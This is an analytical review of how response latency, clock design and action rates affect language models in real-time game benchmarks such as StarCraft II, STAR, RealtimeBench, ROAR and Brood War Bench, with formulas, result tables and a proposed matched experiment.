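Running the same model on a faster host can change its score. StartLux 27B took a median of 0.86 seconds to answer in Snake, which is longer than a tick. On hardware about 30% faster, its typical answer would arrive within the tick, and the snake would turn one square earlier. This wouldn't guarantee a better score, since Clef-flash 9B answered in about 0.3 seconds and still scored only 0.24 out of 100.

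GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, came first in the real-time matches in *Beyond Scaling*, which partly credits highly optimised serving. This is plausible, but the leaderboard has only one entry for GLM-4.6, so it can't show how much the host contributed. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a live test built on a multiplayer shooting game, has the same problem. It used the companies' own services for the commercial models and a local Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, for the open ones, so any comparison between the two groups is also a comparison between hosts.

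### How much of a match goes by

A ten-minute StarCraft II match at fast speed has 13,440 ticks. The table shows how many ticks pass during one wait, and how many decisions a player could make in the match if they started each one as soon as the last took effect.

| Time per decision | Example | Ticks per decision | Most decisions in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ms | AlphaStar's delay | 2 or 3 | About 5,450 |
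| 0.422 s | Median response in JEV-Star | About 9 | About 1,420 |
| 19 s | GPT-6.1-sol's average in six other games | About 420 | 31 |
| 99 s | The slowest model in *Orak* | About 2,200 | 6 |

These figures are upper limits. AlphaStar observed the game only every 370 milliseconds on average, which gives about 1,600 decisions in ten minutes. *JEV-Star*, capped at one request a second, logged between 510 and 550 decisions per ten minutes of play. The figure for GPT-6.1-sol is only a rough guide to StarCraft, because its median response time varied from 5 seconds in a Flappy Bird-style game to 31 seconds in Tetris.

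Reactions are even slower than the table suggests. If enemy soldiers appear just after an observation, the model finishes its current answer without knowing about them, and only its next answer can deal with them. For a model that works on one request at a time, the wait after an event at a random time averages one and a half times the response latency and can reach twice the latency. At 19 seconds per response, the wait averages 28 seconds and can reach 38. At 99 seconds, it averages about two and a half minutes, close to the three minutes that human players typically keep to one strategy.

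A harness could send a new request every second without waiting for the last answer. The model would make many more decisions and notice the soldiers sooner, but each answer would still arrive 19 seconds after its observation. The answers might also contradict one another, since the model would write each one without seeing the effects of the previous eighteen.

### How long to think: an illustration

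A bit of algebra shows why no single thinking time suits a whole match. This is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose that the quality of a decision rises with thinking time t as 1 − e^(−t/τ). Quality improves quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 63% of its maximum after τ seconds. Meanwhile the situation changes, and the decision's relevance falls as e^(−λt), where a larger λ means a faster-changing situation. The value of the decision is the product of the two:

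V(t) = (1 − e^(−t/τ)) · e^(−λt)

V is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives the best thinking time:

t* = τ ln(1 + 1/(λτ))

Let τ be 10 seconds. For a question such as where to build the next base, λ might be 1/60 per second, so a decision loses half its relevance in 42 seconds. In a battle, λ might be 1/2 per second, which shortens that time to 1.4 seconds.

| Situation | Best thinking time | Quality | Relevance | Value |
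|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, λ = 1/60 | 19.5 s | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Fast, λ = 1/2 | 1.8 s | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Thinking for 1.8 seconds in the slow situation yields a value of 0.16, about a quarter of what was possible. Thinking for 19.5 seconds in the battle yields almost nothing. So a model that always thinks for the same length of time loses more, relative to the best it could have done, by being slow in a battle than by being hasty about its economy.

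If faster hardware lets the model write twice as fast, τ falls to 5 seconds, and by the same formula the best thinking time in the slow situation drops from 19.5 seconds to 12.8. The model still writes about 30% more tokens in that shorter time, and the value of its decision rises from 0.62 to 0.75 because the decision is both better and earlier.

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) reports results from Street Fighter, a game with a very high λ. Agents that responded just 20% faster consistently beat slower ones, and small models did well if their prompts were good. The paper also describes StarCraft as overwhelmingly latency-sensitive, which seems right for its battles but not for its economy.

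The illustration leaves out a lot. It treats each decision separately, but in a match one long thought replaces several short ones, which favours thinking less. Relevance can also vanish at once instead of fading, as it did for the snake. And quality may not rise smoothly with more thinking, because unfinished reasoning can be useless. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek R1's reasoning at a token limit, it usually produced no move. R1 scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length, scored 0.39.

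A model that expects a delay can send its soldiers to where the enemy will be, so its decisions stay relevant for longer. The formula also assumes that the player knows λ, but in a real match, a quiet minute can turn into a battle while the model is still thinking about its economy.

### Five ways to run the clock

Benchmark designers choose how much this delay affects the game, and most choose to give it no effect. In nine of the fifteen test suites that *The World Won't Wait* compares, the world stops completely while the model works.

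TextCraft pauses the clock while a model thinks, so the speed of the model's host makes no difference and the result depends only on the model's decisions. But the result also doesn't reflect how long those decisions take. Artiles and colleagues first had each model play against itself at different levels of reasoning effort, and the highest level won for 14 of the 18 models. If the game kept running while the models thought, the highest level might be the worst choice.

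A test can also **run the game for a fixed interval and then pause it**, as Kim and colleagues do in RTSGameBench. Every model then gets the same number of regular decisions per minute of game time, whether it answers in half a second or 99 seconds. This hides response latency, but some delay remains because each order has to last until the next decision. RTSGameBench therefore calls the model early when certain urgent events occur.

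The length of the interval makes a big difference. In RTSGameBench's full matches, it is a minute. In the small battles of *JEV-Star*, the game waits for the slowest answer and then advances eight ticks, or about 0.36 seconds. *GPTNT* (2026), a cooperative game about defusing a bomb, normally deducts all the time models spend writing, including messages to a partner, from the bomb's timer. In its alternative mode, the timer stops while models write and moves forward by a fixed amount per turn, so writing more uses no extra time, but a model that needs too many turns still fails.

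With a **live clock**, the game keeps running while a model thinks. ROAR runs the game and each player in separate threads, so they can all work at the same time. A player's thread takes the latest observation, queries the model and puts the resulting action in a buffer. The game checks every buffer at fixed intervals, carries out any action it finds and empties the buffer. If a buffer is empty, that player performs a default action. A slow model therefore can't delay a fast one, as it could if the game waited for every player.

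With a live clock, the game runs at a constant pace and every source of delay counts, but readers can't tell which source caused a defeat. Wang and colleagues report latency as a single number, the time from sending a request to receiving the complete response. A rerun may also give a different score if the provider's queue is longer that day. The result also depends on what the game does when the buffer is empty. In ROAR, an action applies for one step and then the default takes over, whereas a StarCraft unit ordered to cross the map keeps walking.

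*The World Won't Wait* adds an **accelerated clock**, which runs the same tasks at 1.5 and 2 times normal speed with the same starting conditions, instructions and legal actions. Doubling the game's speed makes each answer as many ticks late as doubling the latency would. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a collection of 100 automatically generated minigames, can instead slow a game down to estimate how the same model would do on a faster host.

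However, speeding up the game clock changes two things at once. At double speed, each answer is older in game time when it arrives, and the model gives fewer answers per match. To tell which hurts more, an experimenter would have to delay the answers without reducing their number.

### Counting time in tokens

Wen and colleagues wanted a game that keeps moving while the model reasons but gives the same result on any hardware. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym therefore uses a **token clock**, which advances the game by one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens. They tested allowances of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens per step. If the model hasn't chosen an action when its allowance runs out, the game applies a default action. The player keeps moving in the same direction in Snake and in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and stands idle in the cooking game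 Overcooked.

Wen and colleagues tested whether tokens are a fair substitute for seconds by plotting running time against tokens generated on DeepSeek's service. The relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.9986). They also repeated the experiment in real time, with six minutes per step instead of 8,000 tokens. The agent design that had done best under the token clock led in all three games.

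Six minutes per step is very slow for a real-time game. Even the tightest allowance, 4,000 tokens, takes about three minutes at DeepSeek's measured speed. StarCraft II would run through more than 4,000 ticks in that time. The time limit constrains the model only because it reasons at such length about moving one square.

The token clock keeps network delay, queueing and hardware speed from affecting the result, but it also hides real differences in speed between models. A small model that writes quickly uses as much game time per token as a large one that writes slowly, and a decision model that writes no tokens would use none. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can take one model more game time than another. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons across models may be unfair for such reasons. They designed the gym to compare ways of using one model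 or model family, and the token clock works well for that purpose.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Snake and Frogger with a much tighter token clock, as few as 50 tokens per step. The model normally receives a new observation only after it has acted, so it can spend several steps reasoning about a position that is already out of date. When Schneider and colleagues instead inserted each new position into the model's reasoning as soon as it arose, the score on the Snake tasks used in training rose from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step. At 50 tokens per step, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.60, and it reached 0.85 only after training that began with a slow clock and gradually sped it up.

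Even at the fastest setting, models trained to reason under time pressure did at least as well as one trained to act without reasoning. This agrees with the illustration above, in which the best thinking time shrinks as the game speeds up but never reaches zero. But a move in Snake is a single word, while one StarCraft order for nine soldiers might not fit in fifty tokens, even without any reasoning.

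## The same models tested with the game paused and running

The direct way to measure how much delay hurts a model's performance is to test the same model with the game paused while it responds and again with the game running. Most experiments that do this use games much simpler than StarCraft II. Several also change more than the timing, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from delay.

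### A wargame on two clocks

STAR, the benchmark that *Beyond Scaling* introduced in March 2026, is a two-player wargame set in China's Three Kingdoms period. Both sides command identical forces on a grid of 15 by 15 hexagons, under fog of war. A unit on a mountain gets a 50% defence bonus, but moving there uses three times as much movement as moving onto a plain. Players mostly fight with the units they have, so STAR involves much less economic management than StarCraft does.

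Models have no time limit for thinking before each move in turn-based mode, while in real-time mode the battle continues as they think. Every model plays every other in each mode.

STAR ranks models by a modified Elo rating. An ordinary Elo rating R changes after each match by

ΔR = 32 · (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is the score that the two players' ratings predict. STAR multiplies this change by

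M = 1 + αU + βT

U is the share of units that survive, and T is the share of the maximum match time left when the match ends. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the players start with equal ratings, so E is 0.5. An ordinary win is then worth 16 points. A winner that keeps 80% of its units and takes half the maximum time gets M = 1.65, which raises its gain to 26.4 points.

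The winner's extra points seem to come off the loser's rating, because the ratings on both leaderboards average 1,000 with or without the multiplier. *Beyond Scaling* takes a weighted rating below the ordinary one as a sign of "Pyrrhic" victories, but a lower weighted rating could just as well mean that a model lost quickly and badly.

The turn-based leaderboard has 14 models and the real-time one has 18. Only nine models appear on both:

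| Model | Turn-based rating (rank) | Real-time rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1,206 (1st) | 843 (17th) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1,167 (3rd) | 1,085 (4th) |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,099 (4th) | 1,181 (1st) |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,007 (6th) | 791 (18th) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1,006 (7th) | 972 (13th) |
| Qwen3-14B | 973 (9th) | 1,013 (7th) |
| Qwen3-8B | 925 (10th) | 977 (12th) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 877 (11th) | 1,157 (2nd) |
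| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 835 (13th) | 915 (15th) |

"Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer, while "Instruct" models answer almost immediately. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its turn-based matches but only 21% of its real-time ones. Among these nine models, there is almost no relationship between the turn-based and real-time rankings. The rank correlation is −0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

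A model's turn-based and real-time ratings can't be compared directly, because each depends on the opponents it met. A fast model can also rise in the real-time ratings without playing any better, because delay hurts its slower opponents. Comparing two models on the same leaderboard is safer. The best pair for this is the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which share an underlying network. The Thinking version led the other by 128 points in turn-based play and trailed it by 184 in real time. It also gave far fewer orders per game, so these ratings can't show whether it fell behind because its orders came late or because it gave too few.

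STAR did not equalise serving speed either, and GLM-4.6 ran on an unusually fast service. The real-time leaderboard also doesn't divide neatly into reasoning and non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came ninth, 89 points ahead of the non-reasoning Kimi-K2-Instruct.

### StarCraft II without the pause

*Orak* made the same comparison in StarCraft II itself, with three models that are now well behind the best. They played against the built-in AI at two difficulty settings. The scores are win rates in percent:

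| Model | Seconds per step | Hard, paused | Hard, live | Easy, paused | Easy, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 75 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 99.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On the hard setting, the models had near-perfect records with the game paused, but every one scored zero with it running. We therefore can't tell from these matches which model coped best with the delay.

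The easy setting is more informative. GPT-4o won every live match there and GPT-4o-mini lost every one. Latency alone can't explain this, because GPT-4o-mini could make about 30 decisions in ten minutes to GPT-4o's 22, and it had beaten the same opponent every time with the game paused. GPT-4o's decisions held up better when they arrived half a minute late, perhaps because it planned production further ahead, or perhaps because it was strong enough to win despite the delay. GPT-4o had also done better on the hard setting with the game paused, which fits the second explanation.

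The StarCraft scores in *Orak* come in steps of 25, which suggests only four matches per model and setting. Two equally strong models would produce a gap this large in eight matches less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4o's advantage is probably real. But four wins out of four is still compatible with a true win rate of only 40%.

The harness may also have favoured GPT-4o. *Orak* had selected its routine of three calls per step because it worked best for GPT-4o in paused games, where the model won every match with three calls and half with one. The live test kept this routine for all three models. A single call would have produced worse decisions but much sooner, so the zeros in the live test may be due as much to a harness built for a paused game as to the models.

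Three human beginners won an average of 33% of their StarCraft II matches in the same benchmark. They presumably played without pausing, as people normally do, so GPT-4o's perfect record in paused matches doesn't show that it was the better player.

### Six arcade games at four speeds

RealtimeBench, the test suite in *The World Won't Wait* (October 2026), gives a cleaner comparison of clock settings, but it uses arcade games rather than strategy games. The six games are Mario, Snake, Tetris, an obstacle-running game, a river flying and shooting game, and a Flappy Bird-style game. Each game has the same ten test tasks at every clock setting. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as clearing 260 lines in Tetris.

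GPT-6.1-sol, at medium reasoning effort, took about 19 seconds to respond. Jev, a decision model, took about half a second. Their average scores over the six games were:

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Live | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times live speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| 2 times live speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in every game except the river shooter, but with them running, it did worse in all six. It cleared no lines in Tetris, and its Snake score was equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games.

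Speeding up the games further hardly changed GPT-6.1-sol's score, because it was already almost as low as it could go. The test therefore shows that 19 seconds is far too slow for these games, but not how quickly the score would rise if the same model became faster. Two other models had intermediate speeds. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, at 1.6 seconds, scored 6.0, and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, at 7.7 seconds, scored 2.4. These scores give only a rough idea of the effect of speed, because the models also make different decisions.

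Fast responses did not guarantee a high score either. JevK5 4B had the shortest average response time, at 0.25 seconds, and scored 7.4. StartLux 27B took more than three times as long and had the highest score, 16.6. Jev itself scored about half as much with the games running as with them paused, even though it usually answered within a second.

The size of these losses can't carry over to strategy games. A snake that turns one square late may die, and nothing useful happens while the model thinks. In StarCraft, workers keep mining and soldiers keep marching to where they were last sent. If the order for a new barracks arrives 19 seconds late, the barracks is delayed by 19 seconds, which sets the player back but seldom loses the match.

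Two things probably carry over. A ranking of models from paused games can reverse when the game runs, as it also did in STAR. An order that was right when the model chose it can be wrong by the time it takes effect, which should happen often in StarCraft's battles.

Results from the Flappy Bird-style game suggest that choosing a sequence of actions at once may reduce the effect of delay. The model chooses among eight complete schedules of wing flaps, and the bird follows the chosen schedule until the next answer. Jev scored 6.9 with the game paused, 7.1 live and 7.7 at one and a half times the speed. *The World Won't Wait* offers the schedules as a possible reason for these steady scores but does not test it. Queued orders in a strategy game work in a similar way. The schedules did not prevent a large drop for GPT-6.1-sol, which typically took 5.5 seconds to answer in this game and fell from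 33.2 to 2.0.

### Slowing down and speeding up one model

GPT-6.1-sol and Jev differ in much more than speed. To isolate the effect of delay, an experimenter can slow down one model and leave everything else alone. Wang and colleagues did this in ROAR, their multiplayer shooting game, with Qwen-3.5 27B running on their own hardware. The game advanced every 250 milliseconds, and they held back the model's answers by up to three seconds. Scores run from 0 to 1:

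| Added delay | Median response time | Score playing alone | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 s | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 s | 0.46 s | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 1 s | 1.21 s | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 3 s | 3.21 s | 0.14 | 0.12 |

This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that delay by itself lowers scores, because the model, the host and the instructions all stayed the same. But the delay made the answers both older and fewer, and the model's effective action frequency fell from 0.74 to 0.08. An action in ROAR lasts for only one step, so the character stood still for most of the match, and the same delay might harm a StarCraft army less.

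Delay also does not explain all the results in ROAR. When the game waited for the models, Gemini-3.1 Pro made better decisions than Qwen, scoring 0.93 against 0.36 when playing alone. With the game running, Gemini normally took 3.24 seconds, almost exactly as long as Qwen with the longest added delay, and it still scored higher than the slowed Qwen, with 0.22 against 0.14 when playing alone and 0.13 against 0.02 in the cooperative level. Without added delay, however, Qwen beat Gemini in both levels, scoring 0.31 and 0.18.

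The fastest model, Gemma-4 E4B, answered in under a tenth of a second. Playing alone, it scored 0.06 when the game was paused for its answers and zero when the game kept running. A simple rule-based bot scored 0.37 at every clock setting.

Some models appeared to improve when the game ran without pausing. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.21 in the level where four players fight one another. Wang and colleagues suggest that its stronger opponents played worse, and that Haiku didn't necessarily play better. The models that climbed STAR's real-time leaderboard may also have risen because their opponents played worse.

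Wang and colleagues also ran two other multiplayer environments in real time, one about building and one about cooking. With the game advancing every 40 milliseconds, Gemini's success rate fell from 0.45 to 0.40 in the building tasks, stayed at 0.55 in the cooking tasks, and fell from 0.70 to 0.05 in ROAR's cooperative level. They warn against generalising to whole genres from three environments, but the pattern is consistent with a strategy game's economy tolerating delay much better than its battles.

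*Win Fast or Lose Slow* did the reverse and sped models up by compressing them. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits makes it faster, but too much compression ruins its answers. In Street Fighter, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 played against an uncompressed copy of itself that took 349 milliseconds to respond:

| Compression of the 3B model | Response time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
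| All layers at 8 bits | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 30% of layers at 4 bits, the rest at 8 | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% at 4 bits | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% at 4 bits | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% at 4 bits | 153 ms | 0% |

Compression to 8 bits usually leaves a model's answers almost unchanged, so the first row is close to a pure test of speed. The version that responded 127 milliseconds sooner won 29 of 40 matches. The rise to 80% is only three more wins and could be chance, but the sharp drop below it in the table clearly isn't. Street Fighter also limits the benefit of speed, because each action takes about 200 milliseconds to play out and a model that answers sooner has to wait.

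The same paper has a simulation of stock trading in which faster traders get better prices. When 8-bit compression cut a 14-billion-parameter model's response time from 1.3 to 0.8 seconds, its daily return rose from 17.2% to 23.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed, and the same compression increased its loss from 3.3% to 12.9%. The test used two stocks on a single day, so the exact returns mean little. Still, a model that usually makes bad trades gains nothing by making them sooner, and the same should be true of a model that usually chooses bad attacks in a strategy game.

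### When extra time doesn't help

A pause can only help a model that can use it. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent agent systems in Minecraft, a game about gathering resources, crafting tools and surviving. The systems attempted eight survival stages with the world running and with it paused between actions.

When the models had to play from screenshots with a keyboard and mouse, pausing raised the average score across the four systems only from 20.6 to 24.2 out of 100. One of the four scored lower with pausing, and none completed a stage whether the game was paused or running. Xie and colleagues then replaced the screenshots with text and the keyboard with simple commands, such as mining a block or crafting an item. With these, pausing raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 51.2 to 81.0, and it completed five stages instead of two. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose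 from 48.0 to 70.5.

The measured effect of delay therefore depends on the harness. If a model can barely control its character, it fails whether the game is paused or running, so delay appears almost harmless. A better harness raises both scores, but it also leaves more room for delay to lower the running score.

The experiment probably understates the benefit of pausing. Each stage had a limit of two hours in real time, and thinking counted toward this limit even while the game was paused. The paused agents therefore got less game time to finish the same work. Each system also ran only once per task and setting, so small differences between individual scores deserve little weight.

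### Does reasoning hurt in real time?

*Beyond Scaling* concludes that too much deliberation can hurt an agent's performance when the game keeps running. The results for its Qwen pair support this, and so does an experiment by Wen and colleagues in their Real-Time Reasoning Gym. Their planning agent, which reasons at length before it acts, scored 0.92 with plenty of time per step and 0.05 under the tightest limit.

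But long reasoning did much less harm when the agent could act before finishing it. Wen and colleagues also built an agent that runs a slow planner and a fast responder side by side. It scored 0.90 with plenty of time and 0.58 under the tightest limit.

Wang and colleagues tested extra reasoning more directly by adding memory and several rounds of thought to two of the models. For Qwen-3.5 9B, this raised the median response time from 0.10 to 0.19 seconds, which fits within one 250-millisecond game step. Its live cooperative score rose slightly, from 0.00 to 0.05. Gemini-3.1 Pro slowed from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. It improved slightly when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds but got worse when it advanced every 40.

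Extra reasoning therefore hurts performance only when it takes longer than the situation allows, which depends on the game, the host and the kind of decision. A single win rate for a whole strategy game doesn't separate slow decisions about the economy from urgent ones in battle.

Speed helps a model whose decisions are already good, but the fastest model does not always win. GPT-4o-mini lost matches that the slower GPT-4o won. The fastest model in ROAR was among the weakest, and the fastest in RealtimeBench came sixth of thirteen.

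None of these experiments settles whether reasoning is worth the delay in a full real-time strategy game. Benchmark designers sometimes avoid the question by switching reasoning off. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), for example, ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning in StarCraft II because the latency was excessive. This is sensible if the aim is to get through the matches, but it leaves the question open.

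A matched test would run one model on one host, with the same harness, maps and opponents, in five conditions:

| Condition | Clock | Reasoning | When the answer reaches the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paused | Off | No game time passes |
| B | Paused | On | No game time passes |
| C | Live | Off | As soon as it is ready |
| D | Live | On | As soon as it is ready |
| E | Live | Off | After the same delay as in D |

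Comparing B with A shows how much reasoning improves decisions when taking longer has no penalty. Comparing C with E shows how much the delay hurts results, and comparing D with E shows how much reasoning helps when the delay is the same. Suppose the model won 60% of its matches in C, 50% in D and 35% in E. The delay would then lower its win rate by 25 percentage points and reasoning would raise it by only 15, so the model would do better by answering at once. On a host twice as fast, reasoning first might be better.

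In condition E, the harness would wait for each delayed answer to take effect before requesting the next, so that E and D give about the same number of answers. Another version could let requests overlap, making answers more frequent but no less old. Comparing it with E would show whether a slow model performs worse more because its orders are stale or because it gives too few of them.

The opponents would have to be neither too weak nor too strong, since the row of zeros in *Orak* on the hard setting doesn't distinguish the models. The built-in AI's difficulty levels make this easy to adjust. The test would also need far more than four matches. Each condition needs about 60 matches to detect a difference between win rates of 50% and 75% in four out of five such experiments, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes nearly 400 matches per condition.

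## How many actions language models take and what a limit does to them

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 264 commands a minute so that it couldn't win through superhuman speed. Language models, by contrast, act more slowly than people. The ten best entries in Swerdlow's Brood War Bench averaged between 8 and 26 actions per minute (APM), while people typically manage 30 to 300. *APM is not everything in StarCraft* (Weber, 2011) reports that professionals at the same game commonly exceed 300 APM at their peak. A cap at a human level would rarely affect players as slow as the language models.

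Weber also points out that a higher APM does not always bring more wins, since players who concentrate on steering units in battle may neglect their economy. A slow player can therefore still do well if its few orders are good.

### Orders per answer

Suppose a model works on one request at a time, takes L seconds to answer and gives b orders in each answer. Its order rate per minute is

R = 60b / L

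A model that gives eight orders every 19 seconds has a rate of 60 × 8 / 19, or about 25 a minute. With one order per answer, the rate drops to about 3. The table shows some other combinations:

| Orders per answer | Answer every 19 s | Answer every 5 s | Answer every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 120 |
| 8 | 25 | 96 | 960 |
| 20 | 63 | 240 | 2,400 |

A model that takes 19 seconds per answer would have to write 84 orders in each one to reach AlphaStar's cap on action rate. Longer answers also take longer to write, so the time per answer, L, rises with the number of orders, b.

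The same order rate can describe very different play. A player that gives twelve orders a minute might give one every five seconds, which lets it correct a mistake within seconds. It might instead give all twelve at once, based on a single observation, and then give no more for a minute, during which it could lose a battle.

A language model would mainly exceed a human-level cap on actions by sending orders in batches. AlphaStar's rule allowed 22 commands in any five seconds. A model that sent 30 orders at once every 19 seconds would average only 95 a minute, but the rule would still delay eight orders from each batch.

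If a harness sets a minimum interval Δ between requests, the formula becomes

R = 60b / max(L, Δ)

A rate limit matters for decision models because they answer fast enough to reach it. The decision model in *JEV-Star* could make about 140 decisions a minute, but its cap of one request a second kept it to just over 50.

### What counts as an action

Benchmarks can count the same play in several ways. Suppose a model makes one tool call, a structured request that the harness carries out. The call contains a batch of three orders: twelve marines should attack up a ramp, a barracks should train another marine, and a worker should build a supply depot. If the model sends a similar batch every 19 seconds, its rate could be any of these:

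| What the benchmark counts | Per answer | Per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 3 |
| Orders | 3 | 9 |
| Units and buildings that receive an order | 14 | 44 |
| Actions on StarCraft II's own counter, at up to three per order | Up to 9 | Up to 28 |

The interface also affects a model's actions per minute (APM). If a harness accepts orders for only one unit at a time, the model has to write twelve orders to send twelve marines up a ramp. This raises its APM, although the marines make the same move and probably make it later, because the model has more to write.

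APM is therefore most useful for comparing players within one benchmark. The Brood War Bench leaderboard lists APM without defining an action. If each action were a batch of eight orders, the busiest of the leading entries would be giving about 200 orders a minute, well within the human range. Such a high rate is unlikely given what the models managed to build in those games.

### Brood War Bench

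Swerdlow published Brood War Bench in September 2026, and its page credits a company called Freestyle with powering it. The idea came from a version of Brood War, the 1998 StarCraft expansion, that people could play only by instructing an AI agent. Friends of Swerdlow's who had hardly played StarCraft did surprisingly well. They said they had just asked their agent to attack, and it had built a small army and carried out the whole attack. Swerdlow wanted to know how far such agents would get on their own.

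The benchmark consists of 171 matches on a live clock. Most entries combine a model with a level of reasoning effort, and each of the leading entries played 18 games. These numbers fit a tournament in which 19 entries each met once. OpenAI's models played through the company's coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's through Claude Code. The top ten were:

| Model and reasoning effort | Wins out of 18 | APM | Cost per game |
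|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 10.5 | $20.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest | 9 | 15.8 | $2.10 |

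Among these ten entries, APM and the number of wins are almost uncorrelated (−0.14). Astra won all 18 games at its highest effort and 14 at low effort, though it took half as many actions at the highest effort. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. GPT-5.6 Sol also took fewer actions at higher effort, but its 11, 13 and 12 wins are too close to rank the settings.

Higher effort changes both the quality and the number of Astra's decisions, so the results don't show that taking fewer actions helped it. The gain in quality may have outweighed the loss in number. A cap on actions could separate the two effects. If Astra at low effort still won about 14 games when held to 12.6 APM, that would suggest its extra actions had contributed little to its wins.

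Swerdlow found that older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models were much more aware of the time they lost by thinking but sometimes made the same mistake. He suggests this may be why some lower-effort settings did better.

Surprisingly, Astra cost twice as much per game at low reasoning effort as at its highest. Its cost per game divided by its APM was between 82 and 88 cents at all three settings, so the cost rose almost in proportion to the number of actions. A likely reason is that an agent has to reread its instructions and the state of the game each time it acts, and at low effort the extra reading costs more than the reduced reasoning saves. Differences in the length of the games could also contribute.

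### What the models did with their orders

Swerdlow also tracked what each model had built. After five minutes, the averages were:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 14.7 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| Army and support units | 8.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Buildings | 6.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Unspent minerals | 241 | 249 | 537 |

A Brood War player starts with four workers and a main building, so Astra had added roughly 24 units and buildings. That takes about five production orders a minute, plus a few to replace losses. Even 12.6 APM is enough for this and leaves more than half the actions for scouting and fighting. Grok had added only about nine and had more than twice as many unspent minerals as Astra. It had enough minerals for more soldiers but hadn't ordered them.

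In the most extreme case, Grok issued six batches of commands in a 43-minute game, or about one every seven minutes. Even if each batch had contained twenty orders, Grok would have given fewer than three orders a minute. Early in the same match, the opponent sent six Probes, the workers of the Protoss faction, across the map. Grok produced three marines in one of its other games and two Zealots, the basic Protoss soldiers, in another. Neither force reached the enemy base.

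The Codex entries often sent a Probe, a worker unit, to harass the enemy's workers or buildings. This worked surprisingly well because the opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds thinking about what to do. At 12.6 actions per minute, an agent that thinks for thirty seconds loses about six actions, and the attacker can cause that delay with one or two orders. Human players also use harassment to distract each other, but a person can deal with a single worker in a couple of clicks. Wins gained this way show that the tactic works against slow opponents, but they are much less informative about whether the winner could plan a match.

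Codex often divided its work among several subagents, separate instances of the model that handled the economy, army production and army control. If k subagents work at the same time, the order rate rises to 60kb/L. But the subagents hardly communicated, and the one controlling the army often sent each new unit straight into an attack because it hadn't received the others' plans to build a larger force. Beginners make the same mistake and lose their soldiers one at a time instead of attacking with all of them together. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it timed its attacks much better and its subagents cooperated, so the number of orders was not the main obstacle.

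Claude Fable put more of its orders into long-term development, usually building up an economy and working towards advanced units. It won one match with Mutalisks, flying creatures that require a chain of earlier buildings. In another match, Fable had the buildings for more advanced units but too small an army, and Claude Opus 5 overran it.

All the agents struggled to defend against simple attacks, and Swerdlow thinks a human beginner could have won every game by building defensive towers next to the enemy's base. The low action rate probably doesn't fully explain this, because AlphaStar still played well when limited to about 26 commands a minute, close to Astra's rate at low effort. However, AlphaStar had practised under that limit and its commands took effect almost at once, while a language model acting at the same rate gives many of its orders too late.

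### Actions and errors in STAR

An order only helps if the game accepts it. In STAR, the wargame from *Beyond Scaling*, the engine rejects a move if the unit lacks the movement points for the route, and it rejects an attack if the target is out of range. If a fraction e of a model's orders fail, its rate of valid orders is

R = 60b(1 − e) / L

With 30% of its orders failing, the model that gives 25 orders a minute has fewer than 18 that do anything.

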